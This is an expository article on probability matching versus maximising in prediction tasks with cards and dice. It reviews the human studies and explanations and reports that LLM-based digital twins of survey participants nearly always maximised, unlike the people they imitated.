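# Probability matching and maximising in language models that simulate people

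## The prediction task and the two ways to answer it

In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues gave a standard test of guessing random events to language models set up to imitate particular people. The models picked the more likely outcome every time, but only about a third of the people they imitated did the same.

The test belongs to a line of psychology experiments that goes back to the early 1950s. A person repeatedly predicts which of two random outcomes will happen next, when one is more likely than the other. Choosing the more likely outcome every time earns the most on average, but many people instead divide their guesses roughly in line with the odds, so that an outcome with a 70% chance gets about 70% of the guesses. Psychologists call this probability matching. Koehler and James (2014), in their review *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, note that people do it even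 when they know the exact odds from the start, so it is hard to explain by ignorance of the odds.

### The cards and the die

Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University included two versions of the task in a long survey of 2,058 Americans. They took both from a 2008 paper by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

In the card version, a deck holds ten cards, seven with a 1 on the face-down side and three with a 2. Someone shuffles the deck ten times, and after each shuffle the player predicts the number on the top card. Each correct prediction is worth an imaginary $100, and the instructions tell the player to want as much money as possible. The player writes down all ten predictions without seeing any of the results.

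A guess of 1 wins with probability 0.7, so it is worth $70 on average, while a guess of 2 is worth $30. Ten guesses of 1 bring in $700 on average. Seven guesses of 1 and three of 2 bring in 7 × $70 + 3 × $30 = $580, because each 2 lowers the average total by $40, wherever it falls in the sequence.

The same reasoning works for any odds. Write *p* for the chance of the likelier outcome and *q* for the share of guesses that go to it. The expected share of correct guesses is

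*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

This rises in a straight line as *q* goes up, with slope 2*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. There is no sweet spot somewhere in the middle; the best *q* is 1, and the player is then right a fraction *p* of the time. A matcher sets *q* equal to *p* and is right *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time. The loss from matching is the difference:

*p* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)² = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*).

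A matcher makes the less likely guess 1 − *p* of the time, and each such guess is 2*p* − 1 less likely to be right than the maximiser's. For the cards, this lowers the average chance of a correct guess by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, an expected loss of $12 a guess, or $120 over the ten. The loss is zero when the odds are even, because every strategy does equally well, and when the outcome is certain, because matching and maximising are then the same. It is largest at *p* = 0.75, where it reaches 12.5 percentage points, so the 70–30 deck is close to the worst case for matching.

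The die version uses six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, so *p* is two thirds. Guessing red every time gets 4 right on average, while guessing red four times and green twice gets 6 × (4/9 + 1/9), or about 3.33. This version offers no money, and it asks which color is "most likely to show up" after each roll. Read literally, that question has only one right answer, which is red for all six rolls.

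### What counts as matching

Maximising means choosing the likelier or better-paying option every time. Probability matching means choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right. Many people do something in between, choosing the likelier option more often than it turns out to be right, but not every time. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) call this over-matching in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*. Economists and psychologists use the term "normative option" for the best choice under a stated standard of rationality. Here the standard is the highest expected payoff, so the normative option is to maximise.

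| Guesses of 1, out of ten | Strategy | Expected winnings | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Maximising | $700 | 2.8% |
| 9 | Over-matching | $660 | 1.2% |
| 8 | Over-matching | $620 | 0.5% |
| 7 | Matching | $580 | 0.2% |
| 5 | Even split | $500 | 0.04% |

Researchers differ in how strictly they apply these labels. Toubia and colleagues counted a person as a maximiser on the cards only for ten 1s out of ten, and as a matcher only for exactly seven 1s and three 2s, in any order. They classed everyone else as "other", which put an over-matcher with nine 1s in the same category as someone who guessed at random. Saldana and colleagues had people make 240 choices between shapes and looked at the last 60. They allowed for some noise, counting anyone who picked the better option at least 94% of the time as a maximiser, and anyone who picked it between about 57% and 81%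 of the time as a matcher. Someone guessing at random between the two options could fall at the bottom of that matching range. Because the criteria differ, matching rates from different experiments are not directly comparable.

With a reshuffled deck, the maximiser is about thirteen times more likely than the matcher to get a perfect score, as the last column of the table shows. This may be surprising, because matching can look like the bolder plan, one that gives up a safe 70% for a chance to get everything right. Matching is no safer either, since both players' winnings have the same standard deviation, about $145.

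Matching still has a fair chance of beating maximising in a single game. Suppose a maximiser and a matcher bet on the same ten shuffles. They differ on only three guesses, and the matcher comes out ahead whenever at least two of those three cards are 2s, which happens about 22% of the time. A single game is therefore weak evidence about which strategy is better, and someone who learned only from results would need quite a few games to be sure.

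### Why maximising wins here, and where it wouldn't

Reshuffling makes all ten guesses the same problem, because earlier results don't affect later ones. A player who would say 1 if there were only one shuffle therefore has no reason to say anything else on any of the ten.

The matcher is right that ten shuffles will produce seven 1s and three 2s on average, and this is the correct forecast of the totals. But a guess counts only if it matches the card on that particular shuffle, and the player can't know which shuffles will produce the 2s. A guess of 2 has only a 30% chance of being correct wherever it comes in the sequence.

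Koehler and James connect this with stochastic dominance, the principle that between two gambles for the same prize, a person should choose the one with the better chance of winning. A matcher breaks this principle with every guess of 2. The argument doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, since both gambles pay $100 or nothing. That is why matching has bothered theorists of rational choice more than, say, a taste for insurance or lottery tickets.

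Suppose the cards are shuffled once instead of ten times, and all ten are then laid face down in a row. The maximiser now wins exactly $700 and can never get all ten right. The matcher still averages $580 but has a 1 in 120 chance of a perfect score. Maximising still earns more on average, but a player who cared only about getting all ten right would have to match.

Other changes make maximising the wrong answer even for someone who only wants money. If the 2s came up on every third shuffle, a player who noticed would guess seven 1s and three 2s and be right every time, which would look just like matching to an observer. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, treat matching in random sequences as a by-product of looking for such patterns.

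The odds might also change over time. A player who has to learn them from results, and who never tries the worse option, could miss when it becomes the better one. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* describes this case and a related one, in which a reward stays in place until someone collects it. In that second case, the longer a player goes without choosing the worse option, the more likely it is to hold a reward, so the best policy is close to matching.

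Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015), in *Of matchers and maximizers*, showed that matching can be optimal when players compete. Suppose ten animals feed at two patches, one with 70 units of food and the other with 30. If all ten go to the richer patch, they get 7 units each, and any one of them could get 30 by moving to the poorer one. If seven feed at the richer patch and three at the poorer, each gets 10 units and none would gain by moving.

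None of this applies to the card task as described. The deck's contents are fixed, the shuffles are random, no prize accumulates and there is nobody to share it with. People may still bring habits from messier settings to the task, or doubt that the shuffles are random. Both possibilities are part of the debate over why people match.

Two other ideas are easy to confuse with probability matching. The matching law in animal learning relates an animal's choices to the rewards it has collected from each option, not to the odds, so a player who always guesses 1 satisfies it trivially. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025) traces the law to experiments with pigeons. Thompson sampling, a 1933 rule for learning which option is best, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. A player who follows this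 rule and knows what is in the deck guesses 1 every time.

### Odds on paper and odds learned by playing

The card and die problems give the player the odds. Psychologists call this a decision from description, which *Context dependency in risky decision making* defines as a choice made after receiving clear information about the possible outcomes and their likelihoods, usually as numbers. In a decision from experience, the person has to work out this information from the results of repeated choices.

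In much of the older research on matching, participants learned the probabilities from experience. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes the typical task. A ball appears on the left or right of a screen, for example on the left 70% of the time. The participant predicts its position for hundreds or thousands of trials and gets a reward for each correct prediction.

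*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes several ways people can learn from experience, using the example of two buttons with unknown payoffs. People may first try both buttons without gaining or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. Or every press may count from the start, and people see either the payoff of only the button they pressed or also what the other would have paid.

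Whether a choice is a mistake depends on the format of the task. The ball can only be in one place, so every trial reveals the winner whatever the participant guessed, and guessing the rarer side teaches nothing extra. When two buttons pay out separately and participants get feedback only on the one they press, they can learn about the worse-looking button only by trying it, so some early presses of it are sensible exploration. A 70–30 split of choices could therefore be an error in the ball task but, at least for a while, a reasonable policy with the buttons. With the cards there is nothing to explore, so they are a clean test of whether someone picks the best answer when given all the facts.

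### The models that take the test

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly its output favours the most probable word.

Language models are trained in stages. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses the term base model for the result of the first stage, in which a model learns only to predict the next word across a large body of text. Post-training then adapts the base model to a more specific purpose. It includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, and the training behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and are trained towards correct responses.

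Pre-training and post-training should favour different answers on a task like the card game. People wrote most of the text that a base model learns to predict, and that text includes their mistakes. A base model would therefore have to match often to continue a transcript of the game accurately. Post-training rewards useful and correct answers, and the correct answer in the card game is ten 1s. Binz and colleagues point out that most studies that use models as stand-ins for people rely on post-trained models, because these are easier to obtain and prompt.

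To make a model answer as a particular person, researchers put a description of that person, called a persona, in the prompt. Binz and colleagues wrote short personas in the form of an interview about topics such as age, gender, nationality and education. The full personas in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) are much longer. Each one lists hundreds of survey questions with the response options and the answer the person chose.

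A digital twin is a model instructed to answer as one real person, using a persona built from that person's earlier answers. Any twin is a partial copy, a "lossy representation" in the words of *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), because no set of answers captures a whole person. Unlike an invented character, though, a twin can be checked against a real person. The participants in *Twin-2K-500* each spent an average of about two and a half hours answering questions on topics including their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Toubia and colleagues built the twins from those answers but held back the answers to the card and die problems. If a participant had chosen seven 1s and three 2s, a faithful twin would do the same and give up the same $120.

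## How often people match and why they do it

In the earliest of these experiments, people guessed which of two lights would flash next. Koehler and James trace the finding of probability matching to studies by Grant, Hake and Hornseth in 1951 and Goodnow in 1955. For the large literature of the next two decades, they refer readers to a 2000 review by the economist Nir Vulkan. Saldana and colleagues point out that adults in such experiments usually got no reward for a correct guess beyond knowing they were right. The old figures therefore need careful interpretation, because people choose the likelier side more often when they play for a real reward and when they play for longer.

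For *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017), Feher da Silva and colleagues in São Paulo gave 84 young adults 300 trials of the left-or-right ball task, with a 70% chance for one side. The players at first chose that side about half the time, but they improved quickly. Over the last 100 trials they chose it 77% of the time on average, slightly above the 70% expected from matching and well below the 100% expected from maximising.

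### What an average near 70% can hide

A group can guess the likelier side about as often as it comes up even if nobody in the group is matching. Suppose the likelier side comes up 70% of the time, two fifths of the group always guess it, and everyone else tosses a coin. The group's average is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as if everyone had matched. For any probability *p* above one half, the average is *p* if a share 2*p* − 1 of the group maximises and the rest toss coins.

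The spread of individual scores can rule out some mixtures of players. In São Paulo, the standard deviation between players was 10 percentage points, whereas a mix of maximisers and coin-tossers with the same average would have had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Most of these players therefore scored somewhere between maximisers and coin-tossers.

Saldana and colleagues paid people to predict which of two shapes would win, when one won 70% of the time and the other 30%, and classified each player's strategy. By the end of 480 choices, 13 of the 39 players were maximising, 8 were over-matching, 11 were matching, 6 were guessing at random, and 1 was on the border between matching and guessing. An earlier group showed much the same mix after half as many choices, and in the longer version the share of best choices did not rise significantly over the second half, so more practice of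 this kind would probably not have turned the matchers into maximisers.

Adding a third shape did change the result. With chances of 70%, 15% and 15%, 26 of 39 people maximised and only 2 matched. The researchers also gave both versions to Guinea baboons, which used a touch screen to earn pellets of dry wheat. The baboons spread their choices at first, but most soon picked the best shape nearly every time. By the last of ten blocks of 240 trials, they were all maximising, whether there were two shapes or three.

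The baboons' behaviour depended on the consequences of a wrong choice. In another experiment, a baboon that picked the wrong shape could tap the right one afterwards and still get its pellet. Most baboons then stopped maximising and tapped the same spot on the screen each time. People under the equivalent rule behaved as they had before.

Saldana and colleagues conclude that matching is not the default strategy in humans or other primates. The human data support this for three options. The claim is harder to accept as it stands for two options, which is the number in the card problem, because more than a quarter of the players in the longer experiment were still matching at the end and only a third were maximising.

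### Practice, pay and feedback

Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), gave people much better conditions for learning. They paid for each correct prediction and, after every 50 trials, told people how often they had been right and how often an "optimal strategy" would have been. Koehler and James report that 6 of 16 people maximised in an experiment with 300 trials, and that 8 of 12 eventually did in one with 1,800 trials.

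Koehler and James find it striking how much help people needed. The players heard repeatedly that a better strategy existed, and a third of them still hadn't adopted it after 1,800 trials. One could also read the same numbers as fairly good news for rational choice, since most players eventually adopted it. Neither reading is secure, because the study had 28 players.

Shanks and colleagues' test for maximising also makes the longer experiment look better. They counted people as maximisers only if they guessed the likelier side at least 50 times in a row, and a longer experiment gives more chances for such a run. Someone who picks the likelier side 95% of the time, independently on each trial, has roughly a two in three chance of such a run within 300 trials and is almost certain to have one within 1,800. Some of the eight may therefore have been strong over-matchers, but a true matcher would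 almost never pass the test by luck.

Feedback moves people towards maximising even when they already know the odds. In a 2007 experiment that Koehler and James describe, Newell and Rakow told all players the exact odds before they began, then showed only some of them the result of each guess. Those who saw the results drifted further towards maximising than those who didn't. Watching outcomes without guessing first brings no such improvement. Koehler and James suspect simple conditioning, in which people make the likelier guess more often because it is rewarded more often, whatever strategy they think they are following.

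### Problems on paper

Conditioning of this kind can't happen when people write down all their guesses before seeing any results, as in a problem Rubinstein (2002) gave students. The experimenter draws five cards from a deck and seals each in an envelope. The students know that the deck has 36 green cards, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 of a fourth colour, and they guess the colours of the five cards. Green is the best guess for every envelope, but a student who wants the guesses to resemble the deck would write two greens and one of each other colour.

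In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009), Canadian undergraduates learned that three quarters of the marbles drawn from a bag had been one colour. They then guessed the colours of 20 more draws, earning 50 cents per correct guess, without seeing results along the way. The experimenters replaced the marble after each draw, so the odds stayed the same. Koehler and James later repeated the study with imaginary money.

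| Task | People | Maximised | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saldana and colleagues: two shapes, 480 choices with feedback | 39 | 33% | 28% |
| Saldana and colleagues: three shapes, 480 choices with feedback | 39 | 67% | 5% |
| Rubinstein: five envelopes, no feedback | 124 | about 40% | about 30% |
| Koehler and James: 20 marbles, real money, no feedback | 102 | 14% | 45% |
| Koehler and James: 20 marbles, imaginary money, no feedback | 121 | 9% | 38% |

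The rows use different definitions of matching. In the marble studies, matchers had to guess each colour in exactly the proportion they believed was in the bag, while the shape studies allowed a margin of error. Even so, matching was clearly common on paper, and the marble studies give no sign that paying people for correct guesses makes much difference.

The closest human parallel to the problem given to digital twins comes from a set of three studies that West and Stanovich published in 2003. It used almost the same card game, with letters on the cards instead of numbers. Of 422 students, 264 matched exactly, 133 maximised and 25 did something else.

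According to Koehler and James, maximisers had higher average scores than matchers on the SAT, the American college entrance test, in all three studies. For the card problem, maximisers averaged 1202 and matchers 1163. That gap is less than half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maximiser outscores a randomly chosen matcher only about 60% of the time. The number of mathematics or statistics courses students had taken made no difference.

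Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many well-known biases, including framing effects, do not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, however, they found that people with higher ability were more likely to maximise rather than match.

A person's habits of thought seem to matter as well as their ability. Koehler and James gave people the cognitive reflection test, three short mathematical problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Those who avoided the tempting answers also guessed the more likely colour more often in a separate prediction game (a correlation of 0.40), and the link remained after the researchers controlled for mathematical ability. The correlation is substantial for this kind of study, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

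### Looking for patterns

Perhaps the most influential explanation for matching is that people don't believe the sequence is random and look for a pattern in it. Gaissmaier and Schooler tested this with an experiment in which the outcomes were random in the first half and followed a pattern in the second. They classified people as matchers or maximisers by their guesses in the first half. The matchers were more likely to find the pattern and benefit from it.

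Other evidence also suggests that people match because they are looking for patterns. People maximise more when experimenters stress that the outcomes are random. They also maximise more when the sequence switches back and forth more often than it would by chance, which makes it less random but makes it look more random. When researchers ask people how they made their predictions, matchers describe more complicated rules than maximisers do. Saldana and colleagues explain their three-shape result in a similar way. With three shapes, there are more possible patterns and more to remember, so people give up the search sooner and settle for the best shape.

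Searching for a pattern can be worth the risk. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) compares the possible gain with the possible loss. If there is a pattern, someone who finds it is right every time, which beats maximising by 1 − *p*. If there is none and the searcher ends up matching, the loss is the usual one from matching, (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), which is always smaller than the gain. When *p* is two thirds, the gain is one third and the loss is one ninth.

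One can take the comparison a step further and ask how common patterns must be for searching to pay. If a share *r* of sequences contain a pattern that the searcher can crack, searching is better on average when

*r*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *r*)(2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *r* > (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*). For *p* = 2/3 the threshold is one quarter, and for *p* = 0.7 it is about 29%. This flatters the searcher somewhat, because it assumes that he or she cracks the pattern at once. But patterns don't have to be the rule for the habit to be worth having.

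Feher da Silva and Baldo also simulated how such a habit might evolve. Their artificial animals had tiny neural networks and earned points by predicting a repeating string of 0s and 1s, in which two thirds of the digits were 1s. The best predictors bred in each of 1,000 generations. The animals predicted strings almost perfectly when these were short enough for the networks to learn, and otherwise predicted 1 every time. The researchers then shuffled the digits. The animals that had mastered short strings matched and were right about 56% of the time, while those that had never learned a pattern kept predicting 1 and were right about 67% of the time.

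The simulation shows only that matching can arise as a side effect of something useful. Each animal had evolved to reproduce one particular pattern, and its evolution had not prepared it for a random sequence. Many people, by contrast, match even when they are told that a sequence is random.

The argument also has a gap. Koehler and James ask why a person who is looking for a pattern wouldn't guess the likelier side in the meantime, since this would have no downside and would leave more attention for the search. They suggest that a person may instead decide first to guess seven greens and three reds, and only then look for a pattern to work out where to put the reds.

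One possible answer, which Feher da Silva and colleagues take from work by Plonsky and others, is that pattern-seekers rely on very few observations. A pattern-seeker looks at the last several outcomes, recalls when the same run came up before, and guesses whatever usually followed. Long runs seldom recur, so there may be only a few earlier cases to go on. If the likelier side comes up 70% of the time, a pattern-seeker with three earlier cases will guess it with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. With only one earlier case, the probability is 70%, so the pattern-seeker matches without intending to.

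The most direct test of the pattern explanation is Koehler and James's marble study, which had four versions. Half of the students watched 40 draws one at a time, and half heard only the totals. Half then guessed the next 20 marbles one by one, and half stated only how many times they would guess each colour. Students who heard only totals and gave only totals had no pattern to study and no way to use one. If people matched because they were looking for patterns, that group should have matched less than the others.

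Matching was about equally common in all four versions. When the researchers repeated the study, the group with totals at both stages had the most exact matchers, 24 of the 46. People may well search for patterns when they watch a flashing light, but that search can't be necessary for matching.

### An answer that comes too easily

Koehler and James prefer an explanation they call expectation matching. When someone hears that a die with seven green faces and three red ones will be rolled ten times, they think "seven greens, three reds" almost at once. This forecast is correct, but they then use it to answer the different and harder question of what to guess. Working out what each strategy would earn takes deliberate effort, and many people never try because they already have an answer that seems good enough.

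In West and Stanovich's card study, people seem to have ordered their guesses to make a plausible sequence. Only 3.3% guessed the rarer letter for the first card, but 34% guessed it for the third, more than for any other card.

If people match because they forecast the whole sequence, then anything that keeps them from thinking about the sequence as a whole should reduce matching. James and Koehler tested this in *Banking on a Bad Bet* (2011). Some people predicted the same game ten times, while others predicted ten different games once each, such as a wheel of fortune, a draw from a bingo cage and a roll of a die. Every game had a 70% outcome and a 30% outcome, so the best strategy for both groups was to always predict the 70% outcome. Among people with one repeated game, 38% matched and 44% maximised. Among people with ten different games, 3% matched and 70% maximised.

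In another experiment, the researchers gave everyone the same die problem and varied only a warm-up question. People matched more when the question was how many of the ten rolls would come up each colour, and maximised more when it was which colour was more likely on any single roll. Evidently, small differences in how a problem directs attention can change the results a good deal.

Encouraging people to think harder also leads more of them to maximise. Koehler and James describe a study by Kogler and Kühberger, who used Rubinstein's envelopes. When they presented the problem as a kind of lottery, 15% of people maximised and 61% matched. When they called it a test of statistical competence and advised people to reconsider their first answers, 43% maximised and 37% matched. Most people in the lottery group matched even though they had four colours to choose from, so extra options may discourage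 matching only where people have to learn from a stream of outcomes.

Some people who match recognise that maximising earns more when they see the two strategies side by side. After the marble game, Koehler and James described several hypothetical players and asked which would earn the most. Of the 46 exact matchers, 18 ranked maximising above matching, as did 15 of the 46 in the repeat study. Across both studies, only 2 of the 25 people who had maximised ranked matching higher. In a later game with coins hidden under cups, people who compared the two strategies before they played were more likely to maximise and less likely to match.

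Most of the matchers, however, did not change their minds when maximising was described to them, as they should have if it simply hadn't occurred to them. Recent online experiments suggest that many matchers also don't know that matching is less successful. Players had to find ten quarters under pairs of green and purple cups, with a spinner giving green a 70% chance each time. They also estimated how many quarters a player would find on average with each strategy. People who matched put both strategies at about six. People who maximised put maximising at 6.9 and matching at 5.2, which is much closer to the truth.

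Experiments on mental load fit the account less well. If matching is the effortless response, people should match more when they are distracted or tired. In one experiment a second task made people match less, and in another it made no difference. Koehler and James reply that matching may be easy to think of but laborious to carry out, since a matcher has to keep track of past guesses over a long session while a maximiser just presses the same key. They acknowledge that nobody had tested this directly. People making ten guesses on a sheet of paper have little to keep track of, so these experiments are weaker evidence against the account in that case.

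### Trying things out and trusting recent results

Feher da Silva and colleagues take a different approach. They treat the guesser as a learner who keeps a running score for each side and never thinks about proportions at all. In the simplest version of their model, a side's score shrinks by a constant factor *d* on every trial, and goes up by 1 if the ball has just appeared there. The probability of guessing left is then

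1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*(*L* − *R*))),

where *L* and *R* are the two scores and *θ* measures how strictly the learner follows them. At *θ* = 0 the learner guesses at random, and as *θ* grows the learner sticks more and more closely to the side with the higher score.

If the ball appears on the left 70% of the time and *d* is 0.9, each trial adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the left side's lead on average, while a tenth of the existing lead fades, so the lead settles at around 4. If *θ* is 0.3, the learner then guesses left about three times in four, close to the 77% that the players in São Paulo reached. With perfect memory (*d* = 1), the lead would keep growing and the learner would eventually maximise. A learner who remembers only the latest outcome (*d* = 0) and follows the scores strictly would repeat whatever came up last, and so would match exactly.

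The full model also separates forgetting from a deliberate emphasis on recent outcomes, and it represents pattern search by letting the learner keep separate scores for different recent histories. After fitting it to their players' choices, the researchers estimated that 85% of the players were looking for patterns, mostly ones in which an outcome depended on the previous one or two. Pattern search reduced performance by only 6%, compared with 19% for exploration (trying the other side now and then) and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes.

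If those figures are right, pattern search is widespread but does limited damage. The figure for exploration is somewhat doubtful, because players gain nothing by exploring in the ball task. The researchers suggest that uncertainty may set off exploration even where it is useless. But the model counts any choice that departs from the running scores as "exploration", so a player who deliberately aimed for seven lefts and three rights would count as an explorer. The model cannot represent such a plan, as the researchers acknowledge, and the 19% may therefore include some expectation matching.

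During the first 100 trials, players became more likely to guess the common side for three trials after the rare one had come up, and then less likely on the fourth. They may have expected the rare outcome every three or four trials, or they may have been searching for patterns three outcomes long. The effect was gone by the last 100 trials. Feher da Silva and colleagues think ideas about proportions may guide people at the start, with habit taking over as the rewards accumulate.

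### Rivals, changing odds and evolution

People may also match because it worked for them or their ancestors in other environments. Schulze and colleagues showed that matching can be the best policy when competitors share the prize. Some switching is also wise when the odds may change. The São Paulo players gave weight to recent outcomes, which would make sense if they suspected that the odds were changing, because older results would then be less informative.

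Brennan and Lo have proposed an evolutionary explanation, which Saldana and colleagues summarise. Suppose one choice lets an animal reproduce in 70% of years and the other only in the remaining 30%. A population whose members always make the first choice dies out in the first bad year, but one whose members vary their choices survives. Varying choices can therefore spread even though it looks foolish for an individual.

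Saldana and colleagues doubt that this explains much about prediction tasks. The argument depends on everyone suffering the same bad year, which doesn't happen when one person guesses for money which light will come on. It also doesn't explain why young children and baboons maximise more than adult humans do, or why a third option should make people maximise more. Explanations based on rivals and changing odds have a similar problem, since baboons have to deal with both in the wild.

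Studies of other animals help little, because researchers disagree about what they show. Saldana and colleagues list pigeons and fish as species that match, but Feher da Silva and Baldo list them as species that maximise. Differences in procedure could explain the disagreement, given how much a small change in the rules affected the baboons.

### Which explanations apply to the card problem

Digital twins and the people they are modelled on face a written problem with known odds and no results until the end. Several explanations for matching therefore don't apply, because there are no recent outcomes to overweight and nothing to explore. Rewards also can't gradually train anyone to maximise, so a person who maximises must come to it some other way.

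Searching for patterns can still contribute a little to matching, since a player might imagine that a shuffled deck follows a pattern and try to guess it. The marble studies are evidence against this as a general explanation. Habits from competitive or changing environments could also carry over, but the experiments on prediction tasks provide no direct evidence that they do.

Expectation matching and misjudgement of what each strategy pays both apply without adjustment. Almost all the evidence for them comes from problems in which people know the odds in advance. A third possible explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a long run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Koehler and James report that matchers in West and Stanovich's research held this belief more often than maximisers did. It can't fully explain matching, because over 70% of the matchers in that research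 also agreed that each roll of a die is unrelated to earlier rolls.

The layout of the answer sheet may matter too. In the first online experiment with the spinner and cups, people clicked green or purple for each of ten pairs, and 45% chose green nine or ten times. In the second, a new group typed how many of each colour to pick, and only 19% chose green that often. Clicking down one column is the quickest way to finish, so some of the apparent maximisers in the first experiment may just have been in a hurry. Asking for totals could also have pushed people towards matching by encouraging them to think about the sequence as a whole.

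### Mistake or misplaced habit

Researchers have argued about whether matching is "smart" or "dumb", in the words of Koehler and James. Both sides could accept that looking for patterns may be an excellent habit, as Gaissmaier and Schooler maintain, and that a guess of 2 in the card game is still a poor guess. But they disagree about whether people match because they are doing something clever that happens not to work here, or because they haven't thought the problem through.

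In their review, Koehler and James found no conclusive evidence for the clever version, though they grant that the experiments on mental load don't fully fit their own view either. They also allow that different people may match for different reasons, and that some people maximise without much thought. The baboons, for example, presumably maximised without calculating expected winnings, so maximising can't by itself be a sign of superior reasoning.

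The case that matching is a mistake is stronger for problems on paper. People who are better at reasoning match less often, and so do people who have just had a reason to think carefully. When people change their answer after reconsidering, almost all of them switch to maximising. If matching were a considered response to the card problem, we would expect more people to switch to it.

Even so, matching may not be a mistake for everyone. In the last of the online experiments, some of the people who had matched later ranked the strategies correctly, with maximising first. When the experimenters then asked them to choose again on behalf of a new player, most of them still matched. They may not have connected the ranking with the choice, or they may have wanted something other than the highest average. In West and Stanovich's research, matchers were more inclined than maximisers to agree that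 their method could bring a higher gain at a higher risk.

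## Digital twins on the card and dice problems

Much of the research on written matching problems used students. Toubia and colleagues gave the card and die problems to a broader group of Americans, then gave the same problems to a model imitating each participant.

### From 412 answers to a twin

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They aimed for a sample that resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The survey ran in four waves from late January to early March 2025. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave, 2,058 completed all four and make up the final sample. People who stay for four rounds of questions may be more patient than average, so the sample could have a higher share of careful reasoners than the country as a whole.

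The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 279 were about personality and 85 tested abilities such as vocabulary, logic and numeracy. Another 34 were about economic preferences, such as how much of a $5 windfall the person would give to a stranger, and 14 were about the person's background. These 412 questions and the person's answers became the twin's persona.

The researchers held back the other 88 questions to test the twins. Forty asked whether the person would buy a particular grocery-store product at a particular price. The remaining 48 came from classic experiments on judgement and decision-making, including the card and die problems. Participants answered all 88 again in the fourth wave, about two weeks after the third, which showed how consistent people's answers were. Nobody should expect a twin to predict a person's answers much better than that person's own earlier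 answers do.

The researchers turned each person's record into a prompt by writing out, as plain text, every question the person had seen, the options and the person's answer. They replaced any pictures, such as those in some of the puzzles, with written descriptions. The personas contained these raw answers, not test scores.

The researchers gave each persona to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and told it to answer a new survey question "as if you are the individual described", stay consistent with the person's earlier answers, and follow any instructions that came with the new question. They set the temperature to zero, so the model chose its most probable word at each step. All 2,058 twins are the same model with different text in the prompt.

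### What people and twins chose

Toubia and colleagues scored the die problem the same way as the card problem. Six reds count as maximising, and four reds and two greens in any order count as matching. They list the two problems as separate conditions, and the width of their confidence intervals is consistent with about 1,030 people answering each.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) later repeated the experiment with the same personas and six other models. The table gives the share of maximisers in both studies, with 95% confidence intervals for the people and for the one model whose twins didn't all agree.

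| Who answered | Maximised on the cards | Maximised on the die |
|---|---|---|
| People, first time | 36% (33–39%) | 30% (27–33%) |
| People, about two weeks later | 36% (34–39%) | 29% (27–32%) |
| Twins on GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% |
| Twins on DeepSeek V3-0324 | 100% | 100% |
| Twins on DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Twins on DeepSeek V4-Flash | 98% (97–98%) | 97% (96–98%) |
| Twins on Qwen 2.5 Max | 100% | 100% |
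| Twins on Gemma-4-31B-it | 100% | 100% |
| Twins on gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% |

The human results are close to those in West and Stanovich's card studies two decades earlier, where 32% of students maximised. The rates barely changed between the two rounds. This doesn't show that the same people maximised both times, because a different 36% could have done so in the second round.

Toubia and colleagues put the human rate at "about 30%" in their main text. This is right for the die but too low for the cards, and the rate for the two problems together is about 33%. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Marketing Science*, repeats the rounded figure, as do Zhang and Ma in their main text. The difference hardly matters next to a rate of 100%, but anyone adjusting a simulation to resemble people should use the two separate rates.

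Toubia and colleagues report how many people maximised but not how many matched exactly. Of the 64% who didn't maximise on the cards, some probably over-matched, with eight or nine 1s, and others may have clicked at random, so they shouldn't all be counted as matchers. The data set is public, so anyone can count the exact matchers, but that count could include people who matched by chance. Of the 1,024 possible sets of card answers, 120 contain exactly seven 1s, so about 12% of people who clicked at random would count as matchers. On the die the figure is 15 out of 64, or 23%.

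Careless answers can also look like maximising. Both problems list the more likely option first, so a person who picks the first option every time to get through the survey counts as a maximiser. The share of people who worked out the best answer could therefore be lower than 36%.

The twins did not reproduce the strategies of people who did something other than maximise. There were about 660 such people among those given the card problem and about 720 among those given the die problem, so nearly 1,400 of the 2,058 twins on GPT-4.1-mini used a different strategy from the person they simulated.

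Toubia and colleagues in effect asked one model two questions and changed the persona each time, so the large number of twins makes the result look more general than it is. The result is strong evidence that the persona made no difference to that model's answer, but much weaker evidence about language models in general, since another model might have responded differently to the same personas.

### Six more models

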